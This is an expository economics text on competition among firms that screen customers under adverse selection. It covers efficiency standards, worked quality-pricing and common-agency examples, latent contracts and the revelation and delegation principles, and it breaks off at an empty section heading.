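# Competing principals under adverse selection: when efficient contracts need a regulator

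## The setting: firms as principals, customers with private information

A firm faces adverse selection when it must set contract terms without knowing something relevant that the customer knows about herself. For example, a car insurer does not know how carefully an applicant drives, and a bank selling an investment product does not know how much risk the client is willing to bear. Economists call the party that offers the contract the principal and the party that accepts or refuses it the agent. The modern theory developed in the 1970s, largely around a single principal, a monopolist facing many customers. Economists now understand the simpler versions of that case well. The theory of competing principals deals with the harder case in which several firms make offers to the same customers at once.

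Each customer privately knows her type. Firms know the distribution of types in the population but cannot tell which type a given customer is. A firm can still offer a menu, a set of contracts from which customers choose, and design it so that different types choose different contracts.

### The order of play

*Screening Under Competition* (Ho, 2026) sets out the game in its simplest form. Firms post their menus simultaneously, knowing only the distribution of types. The customer learns her type, looks at all the menus, and takes the contract she likes best or walks away. The chosen firm collects the payment. Other models have nature draw the types before the firms move, but this makes no difference because no firm sees the draw. In either case, every firm commits to its menu before it learns anything about the customer or its rivals' offers.

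Customers accept or reject the firms' offers without bargaining. This is also true in *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design* (Horst and Moreno-Bromberg, 2018), which studies firms that sell derivatives (contracts whose payout depends on some other asset or event) directly to clients. *Three Principles of Competitive Nonlinear Pricing* (Page and Monteiro, 2001) models the option to reject every offer by adding a fictitious firm whose menu contains only "no contracting", so that staying out of the market becomes one more choice.

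Theorists often write about a single "customer" when they mean a whole market. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2022), in *Competitive Nonlinear Pricing under Adverse Selection*, give the conditions under which this is harmless. Each contract must depend only on dealings between one firm and one customer, types must be independent draws from the same distribution, and a firm's total cost must be the sum of its costs of serving each customer. The last condition fails for a firm that cares about its total exposure to risk, because the effect of one more contract then depends on the others it has sold.

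### What a menu must satisfy

Let $u(t,x)$ be the value in money that a customer of type $t$ places on contract $x$. If she pays $p$ for it, she is left with $u(t,x)-p$. Suppose the firm means type $t$ to choose contract $x_t$ at price $p_t$. The menu is incentive compatible if

$$u(t,x_t)-p_t \;\ge\; u(t,x_s)-p_s \qquad \text{for all types } t \text{ and } s,$$

so that no type prefers the contract meant for another. It is individually rational for customers if

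$$u(t,x_t)-p_t \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every type } t,$$

where zero stands for what the customer gets by not trading. (For a risk-averse buyer of insurance the price does not simply subtract in this way; one then writes $U(t,x,p)$ and the inequalities keep their form.)

A small example illustrates the two conditions. In Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's model, a client values a product at its average payout minus $t$ times the variance of that payout, so $t$ measures aversion to risk. Suppose a bold client has $t=0.2$ and a cautious one has $t=1$. The firm offers a risky product with mean 10 and variance 5, and a safe one with mean 8 and variance 1. The bold client values the risky product at 9 and the safe one at 7.8, while the cautious client values them at 5 and 7. A firm that could see types would sell the risky product to the bold client for 9 and the safe one to the cautious client for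 7, leaving neither with any surplus. If it posts those prices as a menu, however, the bold client buys the safe product and gains 0.8. Because the firm cannot tell which client she is, it has to give up 0.8 to keep her on the risky product, cutting its price to 8.2 while the safe one stays at 7.

Competition tightens the participation condition. Let $v_i(t)$ be the most that type $t$ can get from firm $i$'s menu. To win her, firm $i$ must make $v_i(t)$ at least as large as what any rival offers her, not just greater than zero. When two firms offer her the same, a tie-breaking rule determines which one serves her.

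Firms also have a participation condition. Andraos and Ghossoub (2026), in *Incentive Pareto Efficiency in Monopoly Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection*, require the insurer to at least break even on average over all types. This is weaker than requiring it to break even on each type, so it allows a cross-subsidy, in which the profit on one group of customers covers the loss on another.

### Nash equilibrium

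Each firm's best menu depends on what its rivals offer. A profile of menus, one per firm, is a Nash equilibrium if no firm could raise its expected profit by switching to a different menu while the others keep theirs. With $\Pi_i$ for firm $i$'s expected profit, $C_i$ for its menu and $C_{-i}$ for the menus of its rivals, the condition is

$$\Pi_i(C_i^*,C_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; \Pi_i(C_i,C_{-i}^*) \qquad \text{for every firm } i \text{ and every menu } C_i \text{ open to it}.$$

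In a pure equilibrium, each firm picks one menu for certain. In a mixed equilibrium, firms may choose among menus at random, and no firm could gain by changing its odds. One reason to allow random choice is that the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists require strategies that can be averaged. Probability distributions over menus meet this requirement, but Page and Monteiro note that menus themselves do not.

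The definition does not require efficiency. It rules out gains that one firm could make alone, but several firms, or firms and customers together, might still all be able to do better.

### Three standards of efficiency

An allocation is first-best efficient if a planner who knew every customer's type could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Second-best efficiency, which much of the literature calls incentive efficiency, compares the market only with what a planner who also does not know types could achieve. In *Efficient Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection*, Bisin and Gottardi (2006) define an allocation in an insurance market as second-best efficient if it is feasible and incentive compatible, and no other feasible and incentive compatible allocation makes one type better off without making another worse off.

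Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the gap between the two standards with one seller and one buyer, each with a privately known value for a single object. The seller's value is 0 or 80, the buyer's is 100 or 20, and each value is equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and sets the price halfway between. A seller with value 0 who answers honestly gets 10 or 50 with equal chance, an average of 30. If he claims a value of 80, he sells only to a buyer with value 100, but at a price of 90, for an average of 45. He therefore lies, and the plan fails. Myerson finds that even under the best incentive compatible plan, a worthwhile trade falls through one time in twelve. That plan is wasteful by the first-best standard but efficient by the second-best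 standard, because no arrangement that leaves both parties free to lie and free to refuse can lower the failure rate.

Hidden information does not always cause such a loss. Myerson shows that if the person whose value is 20 or 100 owns the object at the start, a flat price of 50 always leaves it with whoever values it more.

The second-best standard depends on when one judges people's welfare. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency by this timing and by whether one takes incentive constraints into account. In Myerson's example, both parties prefer the plan with the fewest failed trades before they know their values, but that plan gives no gain to a seller who values the object at 80. For customers who already know their types when they choose, Bisin and Gottardi's type-by-type comparison is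 the natural one. It is a weak test, since it leaves the division of the gains open. Andraos and Ghossoub prove that a menu is incentive efficient if it maximises any weighted sum of the customers' and the insurer's welfare, with positive weight on each, subject to incentive compatibility and individual rationality.

The remaining standard is joint efficiency for the firms. An outcome meets it if it maximises the firms' total profit or, where they trade to shed risk, minimises their total risk. Customers' interests count only insofar as customers can refuse a contract, so a cartel that maximised its members' total profit would meet the standard. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg call allocations that minimise the firms' aggregate risk "socially efficient", but the term does not take customers' gains into account.

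A claim that a market is inefficient is incomplete unless it states the standard of efficiency. A market may fall short of the first best only because information is hidden, and a regulator who cannot see customers' types cannot fix that. A second-best failure is more serious, because a planner with no better information could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, argue separately that everyone could gain if high-risk customers revealed their risk, and that the equilibrium may be improvable even with the information available.

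### Why the welfare theorems do not settle the matter

By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient under suitable conditions, meaning that no one can be made better off without harming someone else. By the second, any efficient allocation can arise as a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of wealth. Both theorems assume that buyers and sellers take prices as given, but a firm that posts a menu sets its own prices. Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers, for example, set both the price of a policy and the amount of cover. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg explain that they study Nash equilibria and the firms' total risk instead because the firms do not take prices as given.

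Even price-taking would not guarantee efficiency. Bisin and Gottardi examine an insurance market in which firms and customers take prices as given and firms can observe everything a customer buys. The only friction is that risk types are hidden. Equilibria always exist, but they are not in general incentive efficient. A policy meant for low-risk customers must not tempt high-risk ones, so what one group buys limits what firms can offer the other. Bisin and Gottardi liken this to pollution, a side effect on other people that nobody pays for.

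This removes the general guarantee that competition in menus is efficient, without proving that it is inefficient. Whether it is efficient depends on the details of each market.

### Two distinctions that decide most of the answers

With private values, a customer's type affects how much she wants a contract but not what it costs the firm to supply it. A phone, for example, costs its maker the same however much the buyer wants it. With common values, the type also affects the firm's cost, as in car insurance. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, the expected profit on a policy falls as the buyer's probability of an accident rises, so the insurer expects to earn less from a riskier customer than from a safer one who pays the same premium for the same cover.

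Whether a market has private or common values depends more on what kind of information is hidden than on the industry. For example, a risk-neutral insurer would be in a private-value market if it could observe each customer's risk of loss and only her dislike of risk were hidden. *On Competitive Equilibria with Asymmetric Information* (2008) considers firms that compete with exclusive contracts under constant returns (doubling the trade doubles the cost), and finds that hidden information matters only if values are common.

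Contracts are exclusive when a customer can deal with only one firm, and non-exclusive when she can combine contracts from several. *Nonexclusive competition in the market for lemons* (Attar, Mariotti and Salanié, 2011) gives car insurance as an example of exclusivity, since the law typically forbids a driver to take out several policies on one vehicle. Life insurance in the United States is non-exclusive because a person can hold policies from several companies.

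Incentive compatibility depends on exclusivity. Suppose an insurer keeps high-risk customers away from its cheap policy by making the cover small. This works if each customer can buy only one policy. If she can buy a second small policy elsewhere, she chooses among combinations, worth $u(t,x_1+x_2)-p_1-p_2$, and a menu that was incentive compatible on its own may no longer be. Mariotti, Attar and Salanié, in *The Social Costs of Side Trading*, study a planner who cannot stop customers from trading with other firms on the side. They conclude that, under adverse selection, an allocation cannot in general be both second-best efficient and proof against such trades.

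### The question

Firms pursue their own profit or safety, and customers take the offer they like best. The question here is whether the firms' own incentives lead to the efficient outcome, by whichever standard one has named, when other outcomes are also possible. A theory of menus cannot settle whether regulation is a good thing, because that depends on what a regulator costs, how competent it is and whose interests it serves.

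An efficient outcome can exist without the firms reaching it. When customers are indifferent between two firms, for instance, one way of dividing them may give the firms a larger total profit than another, but the customers have no reason to choose it and each firm wants them for itself. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg accept that the efficient division might not come about without a planner. A regulator in that role who cannot see customers' types works under the same incentive constraints as everyone else, because by what Myerson calls the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any institution is equivalent to some incentive compatible plan. But the regulator may have authority over all the firms at once, which no single firm has, and could use it to fix how they share customers or to order payments between them.

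## When competition is efficient without a regulator

Take a market with private values in which products differ only in quality. A customer of type $t$ values quality $q$ at $tq$, and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Supplying quality $q$ costs a firm $q^2/2$ per customer, whoever the customer is. Each customer buys one unit or nothing. A sale to type $t$ creates a surplus of $tq-q^2/2$, which is largest at $q=t$, where it equals $t^2/2$. The first-best surplus, averaged over all types, is therefore $1/6$.

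### One seller, then two

A monopolist who could observe buyers' types would sell quality $t$ to a buyer of type $t$ at the highest price she is willing to pay. This outcome is efficient, and the monopolist keeps all the surplus.

Now hide the types. Let $u(t)$ be what type $t$ gains from the menu. A customer with a slightly higher type could take the contract meant for type $t$ and would value it more, by $q(t)$ per unit of difference in type. Incentive compatibility therefore forces $u$ to rise at the rate $q(t)$. If the firm raises the quality it sells to type $t$, it must leave more to every type above her, and there are $1-t$ of those. Its average profit is

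$$\int_0^1 \Big[\,tq(t)-\tfrac12 q(t)^2-(1-t)\,q(t)\Big]\,dt ,$$

where the last term is the information rent, the gain customers keep because the firm cannot see who they are. Maximising type by type gives $q=2t-1$ above one half and no sale below it. On the types it serves, the surplus is $t(2t-1)-\tfrac12(2t-1)^2=\tfrac12(2t-1)$, and integrating from one half to one gives $1/8$. Of the $1/24$ that goes missing, half comes from the low types who buy nothing and half from the poorer quality sold to the rest. Only the very highest type gets the right product.

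If a second, identical firm enters and both price every quality at cost, $p=q^2/2$, type $t$ picks the $q$ that maximises $tq-q^2/2$, which is $q=t$, and surplus returns to $1/6$. Neither firm can profit by changing its prices, because to win type $t$ it would have to leave her at least $t^2/2$, which is all the surplus that trading with her can create.

No other outcome is an equilibrium. If the two firms earned a profit between them, whichever earned no more than half could copy both menus, cut every price slightly and earn nearly all of it, so profits must be zero. And if some types were getting less than $t^2/2$, a firm could profitably offer them a suitable quality at just above cost. It would not need to know which types would accept, since anyone who takes the contract pays more than she costs to serve.

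| | Quality sold to type $t$ | Total surplus | Firms | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, types visible | $t$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One firm, types hidden | $2t-1$ if $t>1/2$, else none | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Two identical firms, types visible or hidden | $t$ | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

This is why hidden types cause no inefficiency in the second market. The monopolist lowers quality for low types so that it can charge high types more, but a firm selling at cost has no margin to protect. It also doesn't need customers to report their types truthfully, because a customer who faces the firm's true costs picks the efficient quality out of self-interest. (The argument fails with common values, because a contract that is profitable for one type may lose money on another.) *On Competitive Equilibria with Asymmetric Information* reaches the same conclusion for private values in general, given exclusive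 contracts and constant returns.

But the example relies on more than private values. The two firms also have the same costs and sell the same product, and every customer sees both menus and needs only one seller.

### Firms with different costs

*Screening in Vertical Oligopolies* (Chade and Swinkels, 2021) drops the assumption that firms have equal costs. Firms are ranked, with higher firms better at making high quality and lower firms better at making low quality. The paper uses Hermès, Saint Laurent and Coach as an example. Values are private, and each customer deals with one firm.

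Any pure equilibrium has positive sorting, meaning that higher firms serve higher types. It also satisfies a condition Chade and Swinkels call no poaching: a firm would lose money by copying the contract a rival sells to any given type. Each customer is therefore served by the firm that can make her product most cheaply. But that product is generically inefficient, and a different firm might be better placed to make a more efficient one for her.

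The distortion follows a rule that Chade and Swinkels (2020) set out in an earlier version of the same paper. For types spread evenly between 0 and 1, firm $n$ chooses quality so that

$$\text{marginal surplus from quality} \;=\; \kappa_n - t ,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how hard rivals press the firm from either side. The top firm has $\kappa=1$. Setting $t-q=1-t$ gives $q=2t-1$ again, so the top firm behaves like the monopolist and supplies too little quality. The bottom firm has $\kappa=0$ and supplies too much. Its best customers are the ones who might leave, and by overdoing quality it can keep them while leaving less to the customers below. A firm in the middle undersupplies its lower types and oversupplies its higher ones.

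An example with two firms shows the size of these effects. Let customers value quality at $(4+t)q$. A basic maker has costs of $2q+q^2/2$ per customer and a premium maker $7+q^2/2$, so the premium maker is cheaper above $q=3.5$. Efficiency requires the basic maker to serve customers with $t$ below $1/2$ at quality $2+t$, and the premium maker to serve the rest at quality $4+t$. Chade and Swinkels's conditions instead give qualities of $2+2t$ and $3+2t$. The customer with $t=1/2$ can buy quality 3 for 11 or quality 4 for 15.5, and neither firm sells anything in between. Either firm would make a profit of 0.5 on her. The premium maker would lose 0.5 by copying the basic contract, because quality 3 costs it 11.5 to make. It could win more of its rival's customers with some other offer, but its own customers would take that offer too.

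The total loss in this market is $1/24$ out of a possible $41/12$, or only about 1.2 per cent. It comes mainly from the firms' market power, which they use menus to exploit, rather than from hidden types. If both firms priced at cost, customers would sort themselves efficiently without anybody learning their types.

Revealing customers' types to a monopolist removes their information rent and leaves them worse off. But when several firms compete, revealing types lets each firm bid for a rival's customers without offering the same terms to its own, so every customer receives as much as the second most capable firm could give her. In the two-firm example, the firms' combined profit falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$ and customers' average gain rises from 2.71 to 2.92. Only types below about 0.13 or above about 0.87 lose. Chade and Swinkels show that in some markets every type gains. A ban on personalised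 prices that protects customers from a monopolist may therefore hurt them where a capable competitor serves the next segment.

The upward distortion also accounts for the superfluous luxury that the French engineer Jules Dupuit thought first-class rail passengers received. In 1849 he observed that railways ran roofless third-class carriages to "frighten the rich" into second class. Standard monopoly theory explains the roofless carriages but not the luxury. Chade and Swinkels argue that a railway facing a better alternative can charge its richest passengers for most of the extra luxury, and the high fare then helps to sell second-class seats to the middle class.

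This inefficiency shrinks as the number of firms grows. Suppose firms can enter at a fixed cost $F$ and choose their technology. As $F$ falls, the number of firms $N$ grows in proportion to $F^{-1/3}$. Profit per customer and each customer's shortfall from the best she could hope for both fall in proportion to $1/N^2$, so doubling the number of firms cuts each to roughly a quarter. However, the result describes pure equilibria, which Chade and Swinkels prove exist only when firms are sufficiently different from each other, and firms in a crowded market are too similar to meet that condition.

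Mergers have the opposite effect. If neighbouring firms merge and an antitrust authority makes them keep serving the same range of customers, the merged firm still redesigns its menu to leave everyone strictly inside that range with less surplus. Without that requirement, it also stops serving customers at the edges of the range.

### Firms with different products

In the models so far, customers agree about which product is better and disagree only about how much the difference is worth. In Ho's model, they can also disagree about which product is better. Each customer wants one unit and has a separate value, drawn independently, for each firm's version. Firms maximise revenue, and each can post a single price or a more complex offer, such as a partial quantity (or a chance of getting the good) at a discount.

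Ho's main theorem gives a condition under which a firm does best with one posted price, whatever menus its rivals post. Let $f$ be the density of customers' values for the firm's product. The condition, which Ho calls density-regularity, is

$$2f(\theta)+\theta f'(\theta)>0 \quad\text{for every value } \theta,$$

so the density must not fall too steeply. If it holds for every firm, an equilibrium in posted prices exists. If the densities are also log-concave (a standard restriction that rules out separate peaks), the equilibrium outcome is unique.

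A monopolist selling one good does not need this condition, because a posted price is optimal for it whatever the distribution. Under competition, better terms also raise the chance of winning the customer, which can make a menu worthwhile when buyers fall into distinct groups. Ho has in mind groups such as business and leisure travellers. In Ho's example, half the customers value firm 1's product at 0.3 and half at 0.7. Their values for firm 2's product are uniform between 0 and 1, and firm 2 charges 0.4. Firm 1's best single price is 0.3, which earns an expected revenue of 0.18. If it instead offers three quarters of a unit for 0.225 and a whole unit for 0.4, it earns 0.185. The theorem also assumes that customers' values for different products are independent. It still holds if customers who like one product tend to dislike the others, but with other patterns of correlation a posted price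 may no longer be the best reply.

Posted prices remove the distortion that menus create, because nobody buys a deliberately spoiled product, but they are still above cost, so these results do not establish that competition is efficient. With two firms and values for both products uniform between 0 and 1, Ho's revenue formula gives an equilibrium price of $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.41. The goods cost nothing to supply in this model, so everyone should have one, but the 17 per cent of customers who value both products below 0.41 buy neither. About 7 per cent of the possible surplus is lost as a result. Everyone who buys chooses the product they like better, since the prices are equal.

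### Customers who see only some of the offers

Identical firms can also keep market power if customers do not see all the menus. Garrett, Gomes and Maestri (2018), in *Competitive Screening under Heterogeneous Information*, study a quality market like the one at the start of this section, with a low type $t_l$ and a high type $t_h$. Each customer sees a random sample of the firms' menus and buys from the best. Some customers see only one.

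If firms could observe types, all of them would supply efficient quality however few menus customers saw, and the friction would only affect prices. With hidden types a firm must keep high types from taking the low-quality product, which requires

$$q_l \;\le\; \frac{u_h-u_l}{t_h-t_l},$$

where $u_h$ and $u_l$ are what the two types gain from its menu. The wider the gap between those gains, the better the low-quality product can be. In equilibrium the firms post different menus, some more generous to everybody than others, and the generous ones favour high types most because those sales are the most profitable. So the generous firms are also the more efficient. When costs are $q^2/2$ and prices fall all the way to cost, the bound on $q_l$ is $(t_h+t_l)/2$. This is more than the efficient $t_l$, and the constraint no longer bites.

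Competition therefore helps in this market, though prices can be misleading. If customers start to see more menus, the low-quality product may become more expensive because its quality has risen by more than enough to make up for the higher price. The model also predicts higher profit per sale on premium versions, and Garrett and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern for cars in Europe and for personal computers.

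The same friction can have the opposite effect when the hidden information concerns what the firm is getting. In *Screening and Adverse Selection in Frictional Markets* (Lester, Shourideh and colleagues, 2019), the uninformed parties are buyers, and each seller knows whether her good is of low or high quality. What a seller trades and the price she gets depend jointly on the severity of adverse selection and the concentration of market power. An earlier version of the paper (2015) shows how competition affects welfare. Each seller receives two offers with probability $\pi$ and one otherwise, so a higher $\pi$ means more competition. As $\pi$ increases, welfare first rises and then falls if high-quality goods are scarce, but falls throughout if they are common.

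The reason is again a gap in gains, now with the sign reversed. Low-quality sellers always sell everything, and high-quality sellers signal their quality by keeping part of the good. The fraction they sell is

$$x_h \;=\; 1-\frac{u_h-u_l}{c_h-c_l},$$

where $c_h$ and $c_l$ are what the two kinds of good are worth to their owners. A wider gap now means less trade. A buyer with no rivals who expects mostly high-quality sellers pays everyone enough to part with the whole good, and since that is already efficient, competition can only do damage. If high-quality sellers are rare, the lone buyer gives up on them, and some competition helps by raising what low-quality sellers receive. But once competition widens the gap again, trade shrinks. Bannier, Feess and Packham (2014), in *Incentive schemes, private information and the double-edged role of competition for agents*, found a similar hump in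 a labour market where workers' hidden ability affects firms' profits.

So the case for unlimited competition again depends on private values, but it holds even if customers do not see every offer, as long as they come to see enough of them.

### One customer who needs several firms

In every market so far, the firms sell substitutes. Under common agency, one agent deals with several principals at once, and each principal's terms affect what the others can get from her. In a variant of the opening example, the product needs two components, both of quality $q$ and each from a different firm. One component alone is worthless. Each component costs $q^2/4$, so the total cost is the same as before. The firms post price schedules $P_1(q)$ and $P_2(q)$.

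Firm 1 faces a customer whose value for its component is $tq-P_2(q)$. Like the monopolist, it counts the rent it must leave to higher types, so for each type it maximises $(2t-1)q-P_2(q)-q^2/4$. This gives $P_2'(q)=2t-1-q/2$, and firm 2's problem gives the same expression for $P_1'(q)$. The customer, for her part, buys quality up to the point where $t=P_1'(q)+P_2'(q)$. Putting these together,

$$q \;=\; 3t-2 \;=\; t-2(1-t).$$

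A single firm would subtract $1-t$ from the efficient quality to reduce the customer's rent. Two firms each subtract $1-t$, and with $n$ components the same steps give a quality of $t-n(1-t)$. When one firm holds quality down, the other also loses sales, and neither firm takes this into account.

The result is worse than monopoly for the firms and, on average, for their customers. Types below two thirds now buy nothing. Total surplus is $5/54$, or 0.093, against 0.125 with a single firm. The two firms together earn $2/27$, while a merged firm would earn $1/12$, and customers' average gain falls from $1/24$ to $1/54$. A merger would therefore benefit both sides here, although it would be harmful if the firms sold substitutes.

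Competition between several firms could be efficient if they knew $t$. Each could charge the cost of its component plus a fixed fee. The customer would then choose the efficient quality, $q=t$, and the fees could total up to $t^2/2$. Such schedules are truthful, meaning that each principal's offer varies exactly with its own costs and benefits, so it is equally well off whatever the agent chooses. An agent who faces only truthful offers therefore weighs all the principals' interests against her own. When $t$ is hidden, the firms cannot fit the fees to the customer, so they go back to marking up quality.

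Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, studies when truthful equilibria are efficient without hidden information. They are efficient if the principals and the agent have opposing preferences over payments and no principal cares what the others pay. The result still holds if each principal's payments have only small effects on the other principals.

Efficiency in this sense does not determine who gains. In one of Boultzis's applications, a government buys a fixed number of warships from two yards with rising marginal costs. The government splits the order equally, which halves the total production cost compared with using one yard, and each yard keeps a profit equal to the entire saving. Boultzis also notes that other researchers have questioned, on experimental and theoretical grounds, whether truthful equilibria are the ones to expect.

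When the side effects are large, efficiency can fail even though everybody knows everything. In Boultzis's counterexample an agent chooses an action $a$ between 0 and 1. Two principals pay her $b_1$ and $b_2$, neither more than $a$, and she cares only about the total. Principal $i$ ends up with

$$a-b_i+\gamma\, b_j ,$$

so each benefits when the other pays. Let $\gamma=2$. If the agent chooses $a=1$ and both principals pay 1, all three get 2. But either principal can cut its offer to 0.5 for $a=1$ and to nothing for any other action. The agent still chooses $a=1$, and the principal who cut now gets 2.5. The same temptation undoes every efficient arrangement. There is an equilibrium in which both pay nothing, the agent gets 0 and each principal gets 1, so all three are worse off than if both had paid in full.

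With $\gamma=0.5$ the same zero payments are efficient, because the principals would lose by raising them together. The failure at $\gamma=2$ is a prisoners' dilemma between the principals. Earlier writers proposed solving it by letting each principal's offer depend on the other's, so that each could punish the other for cutting its payment and thus sustain the efficient outcome. A principal cannot do this if its payment depends only on what the agent does.

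## Why firms compete with menus of contracts

So far every firm has competed by posting a menu. Real firms also haggle, hold auctions, ask applicants questions and promise to match a rival's price. If these methods could produce outcomes that menus cannot, the results of the last section would not cover those outcomes. For a single firm, the revelation principle rules this out. It does not rule it out when several firms compete, so economists have had to find a replacement.

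### One firm

Any selling procedure consists of messages that the customer may send and a rule that turns each message into a contract. The messages could be bids, answers to questions or clicks on a website. Let $m(t)$ be the message that type $t$ finds it best to send and $g$ the rule, so that she ends up with the contract $g(m(t))$. Now suppose the firm scraps this procedure and simply asks each customer for her type, promising $g(m(t))$ to anyone who reports $t$. A customer of type $t$ who claims to be type $s$ would receive $g(m(s))$. She could have had that contract before, by sending the message $m(s)$, and she chose not to. With $U(t,c)$ for what type $t$ gets from contract $c$ after paying for it,

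$$U\big(t,g(m(t))\big)\;\ge\;U\big(t,g(m(s))\big)\qquad\text{for all types } t \text{ and } s.$$

So she reports truthfully, and everyone gets the same contract as before.

In a direct mechanism, the customer reports only her type. Because direct mechanisms can reproduce the outcome of any other procedure, a monopolist can find the most profitable way to sell by considering only incentive compatible direct mechanisms. The same result holds when one principal deals with several agents. Incentive compatibility then requires that honesty be best for each agent on average, given her beliefs about the others' types (Attar and d'Aspremont, 2017, *Trading under Asymmetric Information*).

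Shops do not ask customers for their types, and they don't need to. The monopolist in the last section sells quality $2t-1$ to type $t$ at a price of $t^2-\tfrac14$. It could get the same result by posting the price list $p(q)=q/2+q^2/4$. Type $t$ would then buy quality up to the point where $t=\tfrac12+q/2$, which again gives $q=2t-1$. Economists call this replacement of a direct mechanism with a price list the taxation principle.

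### A contract that nobody takes

A direct mechanism contains only contracts that some type takes. A monopolist loses nothing by deleting unused contracts from its menu, but a firm with rivals might, because those contracts affect what the rivals could gain by changing their own menus.

Page and Monteiro illustrate this with two firms, two contracts called A and B, and three equally likely types of customer. Each customer deals with one firm and cares which firm it is.

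| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | B from firm 2 | A from firm 1 | B from firm 1 | A from firm 2 |
| Type 2 | A from firm 1 | B from firm 2 | A from firm 2 | B from firm 1 |
| Type 3 | A from firm 2 | B from firm 1 | B from firm 2 | A from firm 1 |

Firm 1 earns 6 when it sells A and 3 when it sells B. Firm 2 earns 6 on B and 3 on A. These profits do not depend on the buyer's type, so values are private. If both firms offer both contracts, every type gets her first choice. Firm 1 sells A to type 2, for an average profit of $6/3=2$, and firm 2 sells B to type 1 and A to type 3, for an average of $(6+3)/3=3$. The other cases follow in the same way (firm 1's profit comes first):

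| | Firm 2 offers A | Firm 2 offers B | Firm 2 offers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 offers A | 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Firm 1 offers B | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Firm 1 offers both | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

In the only pure equilibrium, both firms offer both contracts, even though nobody takes B from firm 1. If firm 1 removed B, firm 2 would withdraw A, type 3 would settle for B from firm 2, and firm 2's profit would rise from 3 to 4. If firm 2 withdrew A while firm 1 still offered B, type 3 would go to firm 1 and firm 2's profit would fall to 2. A contract that nobody takes but that deters a rival in this way is called a latent contract.

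An economist who considered only direct mechanisms would miss this equilibrium. The direct mechanism with the same outcome gives each type the contract she takes in this equilibrium, so firm 1 would offer only A, and firm 2 would then deviate.

The latent contract benefits type 3, who would otherwise get her third choice, but not the firms. Together they earn 5 in equilibrium and would earn 6 if firm 1 sold only A and firm 2 sold only B, but firm 1 would then add B to raise its own profit from 2 to 3. The equilibrium is also somewhat fragile because, when firm 2 offers both contracts, firm 1 earns 2 with or without B and so has no positive reason to keep offering it.

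*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which a latent contract makes everybody better off. An agent with no private information takes one contract from each of two principals, who can offer A, B or C. If she takes B from both, all three parties get 1. But a principal whose rival offers only B would switch to A, which gives it 2 and the rival 0. Now suppose both principals offer a choice of B and C. If one switches to A, the agent takes C from the other, because A and C together are worth 10 to her, and the principal that switched gets $-1$. Neither therefore switches, and the agent takes B from both. If each principal may offer only a single contract, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is C from both, and everyone gets 0.

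Martimort and Stole give two further reasons why the revelation principle fails. First, the agent's messages may coordinate random choices by different principals, though a direct mechanism can do the same if a randomising device is added. The second problem is harder to repair. A lone principal can safely assume that an indifferent agent tells the truth, but when there are two principals, one may gain by inducing her to lie to the other, and an equilibrium with truthful reports may not exist.

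### What menus can replace

Menus succeed where direct mechanisms fail because menus can include latent contracts. Page and Monteiro prove three principles about menus for the case where each customer deals with only one firm.

The delegation principle concerns plans that assign each customer type to a firm and a contract. If a plan is incentive compatible and individually rational, there is a unique smallest set of menus from which customers can choose exactly those assignments for themselves. Conversely, any choices that customers make from menus in their own interest form such a plan. The firms can therefore carry out the plan by each posting its own menu, without appointing a common mediator.

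The implementation principle extends this to every other selling procedure. Whatever messages a firm invites, the customer's choice of message determines which contract she gets. If the firm instead posts all the contracts she could get as a menu, she has the same options. A theorist can therefore study competition in menus alone without losing any outcomes.

The competitive taxation principle applies when contracts consist of a product and a price. If a menu lists one product at two prices, nobody pays the higher one, so the menu amounts to a price schedule. Theorists can therefore replace a game in which firms choose product lines and pricing functions with a simpler game in menus. Page and Monteiro do this to prove that mixed equilibria exist in a large class of pricing games.

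Part of the revelation principle also still holds, because a direct mechanism can copy the outcome of any set of menus, type by type. But the firms may have reason to deviate from the copy, as with contracts A and B, even though the original menus were an equilibrium.

Martimort and Stole also have a "delegation principle", but it corresponds more closely to Page and Monteiro's implementation principle. It applies to common agency, where the agent deals with all the principals. For every equilibrium in which principals communicate with the agent in arbitrary ways, there is an equilibrium in menus with the same outcome. The menus may have to include lotteries, and the agent may have to randomise. Suppose, for instance, that a principal tosses a coin to decide whether to write its contract in English or French, and the agent's choice depends on the language. If the principal instead only posts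 a menu, the agent must toss the coin herself to produce the same outcome.

This makes equilibria easier to find. Suppose a customer buys $q_1$ from firm 1 at price $p_1$ and also buys from firm 2, which has posted the price schedule $P_2(q_2)$. Firm 1 can work with

$$\hat U(q_1,p_1,t)=\max_{q_2}\,U\big(q_1,p_1,q_2,P_2(q_2),t\big),$$

the most she can get once she has made her best purchase from firm 2. With firm 2's schedule fixed, firm 1 faces a monopolist's problem, and the revelation principle applies to it again. The two-component example in the last section relied on the same step. What remains difficult is the part of each schedule that nobody uses. When the products are substitutes, prices for quantities that no customer buys can change which equilibria exist.

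Menus sometimes lead to a single outcome. In another of Martimort and Stole's examples, two rival wholesalers supply one retailer, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The retailer wants both deliveries to be large when demand is high and small when it is low. Each wholesaler wants the same for its own delivery but the opposite for its rival's. However elaborate the available contracts, each wholesaler does best to let the retailer choose the size of its delivery, so both deliveries always match demand.

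### Asking customers about the market

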